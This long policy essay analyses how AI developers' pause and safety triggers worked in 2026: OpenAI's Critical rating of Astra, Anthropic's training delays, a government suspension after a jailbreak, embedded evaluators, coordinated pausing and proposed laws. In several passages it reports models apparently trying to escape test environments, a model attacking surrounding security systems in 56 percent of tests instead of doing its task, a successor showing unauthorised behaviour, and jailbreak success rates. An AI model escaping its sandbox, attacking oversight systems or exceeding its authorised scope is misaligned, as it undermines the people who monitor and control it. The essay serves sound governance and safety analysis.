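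Anthropic had probably paused already. At the end of August it revealed that it had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month*, the company's later filing for its stock market listing said it had suspended certain cybersecurity tests and its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments. Nolan traces the pause to two incidents reported in late July, one during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and mentions no clause in Anthropic's policy.

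By the time it disclosed the pause, Anthropic had built a system that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape its test environment and alerts a human. It had also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It is not clear whether these measures were conditions for resuming.

Anthropic's conduct makes it harder to credit OpenAI's framework for OpenAI's pause in August. Anthropic, a similar company, stopped similar work after similar incidents, although its policy did not require it to. The incidents alone might have been enough to make OpenAI pause too.

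Employees were also pressing for restraint. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. According to Nolan, some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the pauses but told her that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

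### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence that a written trigger made a developer hold back. When the company announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating, it cited its framework and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a framework requirement. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and tied this requirement specifically to that day's finding. The breach a few weeks earlier may have made the company generally more cautious, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI singled out Astra, which was not involved.

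On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had given any model that rating. The framework's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model applies only if safeguards are insufficient. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI therefore judged that only one of the two conditions for a halt was met, and it began releasing Astra two days later.

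OpenAI does not appear to have changed the rules to allow this. The definition of Critical in *Path to Astra* is practically the same as the one OpenAI gave on 7 August, and "sufficiently minimize" is the standard in the 2025 framework. The company had said in August that it would revise the framework, but it justified the release under the existing one and did not invoke the exception for rivals with weaker safeguards.

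The weeks before 1 September are harder to reconcile with a halt. A model can be dangerous before its developer classifies it. If Astra was already Critical in early August, OpenAI was developing a Critical model while still building the protections for it. OpenAI said it had delayed "parts of" Astra's development. On 18 August it reported that some training and evaluation met the new security requirements and that a significant number of other activities remained paused.

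Whether OpenAI complied depends on how one reads the rule. The framework's general principle is that safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development. If the rule is read in line with that principle, OpenAI could continue any activity that was secure enough and stop the rest, which is roughly what it did. On a stricter reading of "halt further development", OpenAI should have stopped all work to improve the model until the safeguards were ready, which it did not do. *Path to Astra* does not discuss the promise to halt or explain which reading the company used.

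OpenAI also restarted its large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced the model's Critical rating. It said it had first put new safety and security requirements in place, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

**Was Astra really Critical?** OpenAI gave Astra 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, and it exploited far more of them than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In the same test, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

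OpenAI did not read its threshold as narrowly as it could have. To avoid the rating, it could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not the "many" critical systems in its definition, or that tests led by experts do not show what a model can do without human help. However, the rating was less of a burden because the safeguards were nearly ready.

The framework had not specified in any detail what safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model. *Path to Astra* set a standard that requires safeguards to robustly prevent attackers from using the model to develop such exploits, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI published this standard together with its finding that Astra met it, so outsiders could not question the standard beforehand.

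The evidence for the finding was substantial but not conclusive. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to jailbreak it for cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). The true risk should be much lower, because OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to detect abuse, watches for patterns across conversations and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. But a release decision requires an estimate of how often all these safeguards fail together, which *Path to Astra* does not give.

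OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach. The test measured whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a known incident, and a model that passes it can still misbehave in an unfamiliar situation.

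At release, OpenAI limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to people defending computer systems. It declined to give Axios a date for the broader release when it announced the rating, and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. These restrictions are some evidence that the rating had practical consequences beyond a few weeks' delay.

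OpenAI acted on a clause before it had proof, to its own disadvantage. But the company interpreted the clause itself, wrote the missing standard and decided that it had met that standard. OpenAI did not report in its announcements what its Safety Advisory Group recommended.

### Releases that did not go ahead

On 28 September, OpenAI stopped the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to safety concerns among the company's researchers and reports that OpenAI spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. On 1 September, OpenAI had described the original Astra as its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better at staying within its authorised scope, but that improvement did not carry over reliably enough to the successor.

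The framework would have required OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra if its safeguards were insufficient, so the decision is consistent with a written trigger. But a company without a framework might make the same decision if its researchers found that a product ignored instructions. OpenAI itself decides when the model meets its standards.

Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for longer, four months according to a statement by Amodei reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). In a post quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei estimated that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The delay began in February 2026, the same month Anthropic removed the unconditional promise to pause from its policy.

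### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. The main purpose was to give the company time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Amodei said the decision did not follow any incident or a credible concern that one had occurred.

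Anthropic reassigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited internal use of one model while testing continued. But the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to customers three weeks earlier.

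Anthropic had already disclosed what was apparently the same delay in its 26 October filing for a stock market listing. It said it was delaying the pretraining of a frontier model by more than a month to guard against theft. It also warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*.

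Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required the delay. Anthropic disclosed the delay two weeks before it announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, so the formal finding cannot have caused it. The expectation of meeting the threshold might have, because the duty to delay when in the lead also covers a model that Anthropic will develop imminently. But that duty applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, which it probably did not have. None of the news reports on his essay connects the delay with a clause in the policy.

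Amodei had not promised a training delay in his previous essay either. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He committed Anthropic to taking only one step alone, which was to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access like that of employees. By late October, Anthropic had postponed a major training run as well.

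No outside rule governs when the delay will end. Compared with the company's earlier offer to slow down, Tech Trenches observes, this delay "drops the rivals and keeps the exit", since Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory progress. A pause no longer depends on the condition about competitors, but outsiders still can't tell what would justify resuming.

Amodei's broader promise has the same weakness. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. According to Zvi, Amodei does not explain why he expects the company to recognise this and then stop. The promise has only one condition, but that condition is a belief held by the people who would lose out by stopping.

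Anthropic did adopt one restriction with a fixed length, which Amodei calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The restriction doesn't depend on rivals or on proof of danger, so it is much easier to apply than the duties in Anthropic's policy. But it exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt.

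### When the government made the decision

Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, was unavailable for about three weeks in 2026 because the American government ordered its suspension. Amazon had flagged a narrow jailbreak that involved asking the model to fix some code. Kunal Singh and Stephen Casper traced what happened after 1,002 published findings from AI evaluations, 185 of which concerned a named company, and found that only the Fable jailbreak led to binding government action.

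The government decided to suspend Fable 5, and Anthropic's policy did not have to call for it. The government acted on a single finding, without waiting for several conditions to hold at once. That made the intervention fast and hard to evade, but it doesn't show that the government chose the right case. The finding, a narrow jailbreak, may be less dangerous than many of the other 184, none of which produced a binding response. Like a developer, an outside authority can miss a warranted stop or order a needless one.

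### Clauses, discretion and pressure

| Case | What stopped or changed | How long | Relevant clause | What allowed work to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Stronger safeguards at launch | No delay reported | Anthropic could not rule out the threshold; clause followed | Safeguards were ready |
| OpenAI biology rating, 2025 | Stronger safeguards | No delay reported | High threshold; treated as met | Safeguards before deployment |
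| Mythos, 2026 | General release | Four months | None known | Anthropic's decision |
| OpenAI training, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | None for the breach; Critical clause for Astra | New security and monitoring, which OpenAI judged adequate |
| Anthropic training, summer 2026 | Higher-risk environments and some cyber tests | Several weeks | Duty to match competitors; conditions unmet | Not disclosed |
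| Astra, 2026 | Parts of development; release | About four weeks from the first warning | Critical clause; cited | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release | Open-ended | Safeguards required before release | Model must meet OpenAI's standards |
| Anthropic's next model, 2026 | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Duty to delay when in the lead; condition about rivals apparently unmet | Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress |
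| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Availability | About three weeks | None needed; government order | Not known |

Written triggers worked best where they called for safeguards and the developer did not require proof of danger, as with Opus 4, the biology rating and Astra. The duty to act did not depend on competitors in any of these three cases. No developer is known to have stopped because a clause about competitors required it, or to have publicly cited such a clause as a reason to continue.

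No clause is known to have stopped all work on a model. The Astra clause came closest, but OpenAI applied it to only some activities. This may have been sensible, since some of the work that continued was safety research, but the promise of a complete halt remains untested.

Some of the longest delays were discretionary. Anthropic's four-month delay with Mythos and six-week delay before pretraining both went beyond anything its policy is known to have required, so a developer without a binding trigger may still stop. But a developer can end a discretionary pause whenever it likes, and a competitor considering its own pause can't rely on it.

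Discretion is difficult to separate from outside pressure. Both companies had just had embarrassing incidents, their employees were calling for restraint, and both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan suggests that they had begun competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, its shares rose 15.9 percent in a day, according to WPXI. The rise suggests that investors did not regard six weeks as a serious loss. It doesn't show that they welcomed the delay, because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day.

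The record also leaves out the times when a developer considered stopping but carried on. The table's eight decisions to hold back or add protection would be half of the total if developers seriously considered doing so 16 times, and a tenth if they considered it 80 times. Companies have little reason to publish the cases in which they carried on. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026, and according to KTVU, Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Nobody outside Google knows whether its staff discussed a pause in the meantime.

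## What would make a joint trigger harder to evade?

Most ways to evade a joint trigger start with its wording, which a developer can improve without anyone else's agreement. Other remedies are harder to arrange because they take decisions away from the developer.

### Tighter drafting

If a rule specifies the measure, the baseline and the dates on which the developer must compare the two, staff can't pick the benchmark or week that gives the answer they want. Such a rule would have settled in advance whether METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic counts as a doubling.

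Tests fixed in advance go out of date. Anthropic gave up prespecified evaluations in 2024 partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also worried that a fixed test could miss a new danger, or be stricter than the real threshold. A developer could instead fix each measure for a year at a time, and run the old and new measures side by side for a few months whenever it switches.

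In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) makes a more general case against rigid rules. He compares early if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, which a company tries out, finds fault with and improves. He thinks mature, rigorous risk management could easily take decades to develop. He would rather critics looked at how often companies revise their frameworks, and at whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions. This approach is reasonable for testing methods, where frequent revision mostly reflects learning, but less reassuring for the few conditions that can force a stop, because the developer gains from loosening them.

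A rule should also state what happens when the evidence is unclear. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did so, and the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 without proof that they were needed. This is the best evidence that a default can change what a developer does. How well a default works depends on the condition. If doubt about a developer's own model counts in favour of stopping, the developer has a reason to test the model quickly and well. But it can't test a secretive rival's model, so the same default would work badly for a condition about rivals. It would be simpler to leave rivals out of the conditions that start a pause, and to consider them only when deciding how long the pause should last.

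A pause should start and end at different thresholds, but both tests should require the same standard of evidence. For example, a pause could begin when a developer leads by six months and end when the lead falls below three, so that small changes in the lead don't repeatedly start and stop it. Under Anthropic's clause, only clear evidence can start a delay, but a rumour can end it. If ending it also took clear evidence, a delay might continue after a rival had caught up, because the developer couldn't prove it. A time limit would cap any such delay.

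A developer should require fewer conditions to stop a model than to release one. If staff have a 10 percent chance of wrongly convincing themselves that any given condition hasn't been met, they miss 47 percent of warranted pauses under a rule with six conditions and 19 percent under a rule with two. Fewer conditions also mean more false alarms. A developer can make these less disruptive by keeping the first stop short and narrow, as OpenAI does when it gives its staff 30 minutes to disprove a security alarm. One warning sign might lead to a two-week stop on one kind of training, and a longer stop would require further evidence. The extra conditions would then affect how long a pause lasts but couldn't prevent it from starting.

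None of this helps much if the developer can rewrite the rule on the day it applies. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. Suppose instead that changes making a stop less likely took effect 90 days after publication, and stricter rules took effect at once. The narrower research threshold of 8 July 2026 would then have taken effect on 6 October. Until then, the broader threshold would have applied to the models that METR thought might already have crossed even the narrower one.

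Such a delay would also hold up honest corrections. Someone would have to decide which changes count as loosening, since a company can describe almost any change as a clarification. The trust could do this. A determined leadership would still get its way after three months, but employees, journalists and regulators would have had time to object.

### Who may look, publish or refuse

Someone still has to apply a trigger, however exactly it is worded. At Anthropic, outside reviewers see a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The company sends it to them within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report, but has not promised this.

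The reviewing organisation, the individuals who do the work and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These individuals and their superiors also must not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Reviewers should know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The trust approves the choice of reviewer.

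Reviewers see the whole report except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, although the company may divide the sections among several reviewers. They comment on the reasoning, the level of risk, and whether the public redactions hide anything important. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an early example, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

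An embedded evaluator can examine much more than a finished report. In September 2026, Amodei promised such evaluators employee-like access. In an extract printed in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Sam Altman called the plan a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

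Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR must also keep the team's work from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

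METR may publish its findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* quotes the company as saying that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

| Who | What they may see | What they may publish | What they may block |
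|---|---|---|---|
| Board and trust | Risk Report and internal criticism of it | No rule requires them to publish | A Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk; the board can also refuse policy changes |
| External reviewer | Full Risk Report, apart from legally required redactions | Written review, without confidential details | Nothing |
| METR's embedded team | Internal systems, apart from customer data, privileged material and architecture | Findings, subject to narrow redactions | Nothing |
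| Middle-tier evaluator | More than a first-tier evaluator, less than METR | Findings without prior approval, subject to redactions | Nothing |
| First-tier evaluator, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | Nothing |
| Annual compliance reviewer | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | Policy does not say | Nothing |

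The arrangement with METR delivers much of what Amodei promised, but not all of it. Zvi thinks it falls short because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more open during the talks. The day before the announcement, METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about the limits on access. When METR estimated Anthropic's acceleration in November, the company withheld much of the evidence from the public for commercial reasons, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, which cites TechCrunch.

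The team is also small. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of examiners who draw on decades of practice. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic also shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 of its employees, who may report a breach of the policy anonymously. They are better placed than METR to notice a breach, but they have more to lose by reporting it.

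Companies still choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's proposed federal rules from June 2026 would create a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, which would prevent "evaluator shopping" for the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that without such a system, independent auditing would remain "voluntarily-provided" and "company-controlled" until companies made their commitments firm and public.

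Nobody outside Anthropic can veto its decisions, so evaluators have to rely on publicity. That has had some effect, since Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold five days after METR published its estimate. But an evaluator can only contradict a company about conditions it can examine. METR's team can examine Anthropic's models and safeguards, but the condition about competitors depends on what is happening inside other companies. An evaluator working inside several developers would know how they compared, but the confidentiality rules that made them willing to let it in would probably keep it from telling any of them.

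### Stopping together

A shared agreement could remove the condition about competitors altogether. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers, or outside organisations, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and releasing it. The developer does the same for similar models, restricts access to those already in use, and stops publishing related research.
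3. Other developers receive a warning and take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when models reach agreed safety thresholds.

Under Anthropic's clause, discovering that a rival has a dangerous model is a reason to continue, but in the coordinated scheme it is a reason for everyone to stop. One failed set of tests is enough to trigger a pause, so no participant can prevent it by keeping quiet about its own progress.

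The drawback is that one developer's false alarm affects all the others. If five developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly failing a model in a given year, the group would face a 9.6 percent chance of at least one needless pause. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high threshold for danger, but they also want to avoid missing dangerous models, and they leave open how to balance the two. They also do not define which models count as "similar", so a developer that wanted to continue could argue that its model was different enough to be exempt.

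The scheme could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, separate contracts with one auditor, or law. The choice matters because American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares these versions.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
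| Voluntary | Public pressure; each decides alone | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Collective agreement | Promises to one another | High; a court might condemn it without considering its purpose |
| Shared auditor | Each developer's contract with the auditor | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Legal duty | Statute | Largely disappears |

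The voluntary version carries the least legal risk, but it is also the weakest in practice. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. A safety motive might not help, because the Supreme Court rejected that defence when a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks, but companies also have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

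Holland & Knight, an American law firm, advises that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements. It says a court would look much more favourably on a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own schedule, than on a promise to slow down collectively. But the research promise does not oblige any company to pause. Embedded evaluators raise fewer problems because a company can admit them without coordinating with its competitors.

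Amodei has suggested that the government mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, objected in the Los Angeles Times that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere would be outside such a group, but the concern is fair, since leading developers could use safety standards to keep smaller ones out. A waiver could be limited to fixed-length pauses that are triggered by an independent test and publicly explained.

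Researchers could attempt something similar with conditional pledges, in which each promises to stop certain work only if enough others promise too. Nobody has to go first, and a trusted organisation could keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. The required number of pledges is hard to choose. If it is too low, the few who stop have little influence and their employers replace them, while a very high number may never be reached. The pledge also becomes a joint condition if it requires a minimum at each company, because staff at one company can then block it. If each of four companies independently has an 80 percent chance of reaching its minimum, the chance that all four do is only 41 percent.

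There is more evidence that employees would sign a letter than that they would stop work. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees had signed the 2026 open letter on slowing frontier development. But the letter did not commit anyone to leaving their work, which would be a much harder promise to make.

### What the law requires

Existing laws mainly require developers to publish their practices and follow them. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' capabilities and risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Decoder describes both states' measures, and Illinois's SB 315, as transparency bills. None of the three orders a developer to stop once its model passes a capability threshold.

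California's SB 53 can give a voluntary trigger some force, because it requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish. A company that promised to halt under certain conditions and then carried on could be fined up to $1 million, which is a small amount for a company with billions in revenue. The law also lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the change with a justification, so a company could rewrite its trigger to avoid halting.

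The law also may not apply to the text that the public reads. The clause about being in the lead is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls voluntary. Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. Zvi takes this as proof that a company can write one document for the law and another "for real".

European rules come closer to compelling a stop. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can require them to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to going ahead only if they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. The code makes no exception for companies that are behind their competitors, but each company defines "acceptable" and judges whether its own model qualifies. The Commission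 could correct a lenient judgement, but only if its officials find out in time.

### Two proposals from late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. Diario TI summarises them:

- developers assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start to train or internally use a new frontier model;
- government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and regulators can block their training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable;
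- every frontier company admits embedded evaluators;
- a much more capable model may not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency can extend the wait;
- regulators can block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The last principle is a joint condition, but both parts concern the danger from the model, with no test of whether a rival is close. A law can omit that test because it would bind American competitors equally, and Amodei would use export controls to hold back Chinese ones. His proposal is thus stricter than the clause in his own company's policy. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, so lobbying over the numbers could determine whether the law ever stopped anything.

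The waiting period is a longer version of Anthropic's own 14-day restriction. It has the same advantages, and developers could similarly dispute what counts as safety work. They could also dispute whether a model was "much more capable".

Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal for limiting superintelligence. Diario TI reports that the proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives the government no specific role. Companies could adopt such standards sooner than Congress could pass a law. Altman had said in September that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. That is true of what OpenAI does alone, but an agreement between companies to limit development would raise the problems Felstead describes, and a company that stayed out could undercut it.

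OpenAI's blueprint, published in June, had given the government a larger role by proposing a stronger federal centre for testing frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint is a sequence "with unstated prerequisites", although it reads like a list of obligations. Amodei's principles are open to a similar objection, because regulators can't block a model for lacking matching safety improvements until someone has worked out how to measure both the capability and the improvement.

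Critics also doubt that either company would accept real limits. Charlie Bullock, of the research organisation LawAI, said Anthropic's lobbying aimed at minimal oversight, whatever its essays proposed. According to Diario TI, an Anthropic draft bill that became public in October would have overridden state laws, whereas Amodei's essay says states should be free to go further. Others think his plan is too weak even if he means it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would avoid arguments about when to resume, but it would still need a definition of superintelligence, and developers could argue that their models don't meet it.

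### Anthropic's "in the lead" clause, rewritten

One clause can combine several of these remedies. The version below is an illustration that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has proposed.

> Each quarter, an outside evaluator estimates the pace of Anthropic's progress, using a measure and baseline that Anthropic fixed before the start of the year. If the evaluator cannot rule out that the pace has doubled, or if Anthropic's models could replace its researchers, Anthropic will not train or release a more capable model unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust accepts an argument that Anthropic has contained the risk of catastrophe. The trust decides after the evaluator has published an opinion on the argument, and must refuse if in doubt. After 90 days, Anthropic may resume without an accepted argument only if the evaluator has clear evidence that a competitor has a comparable model with weaker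 safeguards, Anthropic has exhausted other ways of reducing the risk, and the board and trust both approve and publish their reasons. Any change to these rules that makes a stop less likely takes effect 90 days after publication, and never during a stop.

The existing clause has six conditions when Anthropic relies on a dramatic acceleration. The new one has two: a doubling that nobody can rule out and the lack of an accepted argument. The paragraph about competitors still has several conditions, but they limit an exception, so each one helps keep the stop in place.

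The new clause also settles an ambiguity. The existing clause applies to a "highly capable" model, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, which was about its overall rate of progress, met that condition. Under the new clause, the overall rate of progress is enough.

| Change | What it gains | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed measure, baseline and dates | Anthropic can't choose a convenient test or moment | The measure may miss a new danger, and staff may train models to do well or badly on it |
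| Outside evaluator makes the estimate | Staff no longer judge their own pace | The evaluator relies on Anthropic for data and access |
| A doubling counts unless ruled out | Poor evidence no longer favours carrying on | A vague estimate can cause a needless stop |
| No finding about the cause of the doubling | One less point to dispute | A doubling that came entirely from buying chips would count |
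| Trust accepts the safety argument | The people running the race don't decide when to resume | Trustees may lack expertise, or defer to the company |
| Competitors matter only after 90 days | A rumour about a rival can't prevent or end the stop | A rival may overtake Anthropic in that time |
| Notice before amendments | Anthropic can't loosen the rule when it is about to apply | It can still abandon the rule later |

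METR could not rule out a doubling in November 2026, so under the new clause the stop would have begun immediately. Anthropic would have needed the trust to accept a safety argument before releasing anything more capable, and the exception for competitors would not have been available until early February 2027. In fact, the company voluntarily delayed the start of one training run by at least six weeks.

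An estimate of 1.3 with an interval from 0.8 to 2.1 would also trigger the new clause, although progress had probably not doubled. Anthropic could reduce such false alarms by giving the evaluator more data, which would narrow the interval. The existing clause gives it an incentive to provide less data, because uncertainty helps it avoid the trigger.

A needless 90-day stop would use up a quarter to a half of the largest lead that, by Amodei's estimate, American developers usually have over Chinese ones, and it could use up Anthropic's whole lead over another American company. If Anthropic is right that careless developers would then set the pace, the clause could make the world more dangerous in the kind of close race that the company worries about. This is the main reason to limit the first stop to 90 days and to allow an exception afterwards. People who think the danger is greater than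 Anthropic does will think the rule fails at that exception.

The other objection is that Anthropic would drop the clause if it became too burdensome, as it did with its earlier promise to pause. The notice period would prevent the company from dropping the clause at the last moment, but not from revising it a year in advance. A limited stop may last longer than an open-ended one because the company has less to gain from removing it. Only an outside authority could prevent the company from removing it, and a legislature might respond to the same pressure by setting thresholds that no model would reach.

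Not all of the changes carry these risks. Fist and Khan recommend that governments begin with policies that do little harm if the danger turns out to be overblown, and developers could choose among the clause's paragraphs in the same way. Fixing a measure for the year, publishing an evaluator's opinion and giving notice of amendments would do Anthropic very little harm if its models were safe. It could adopt all three without settling the argument about competitors.
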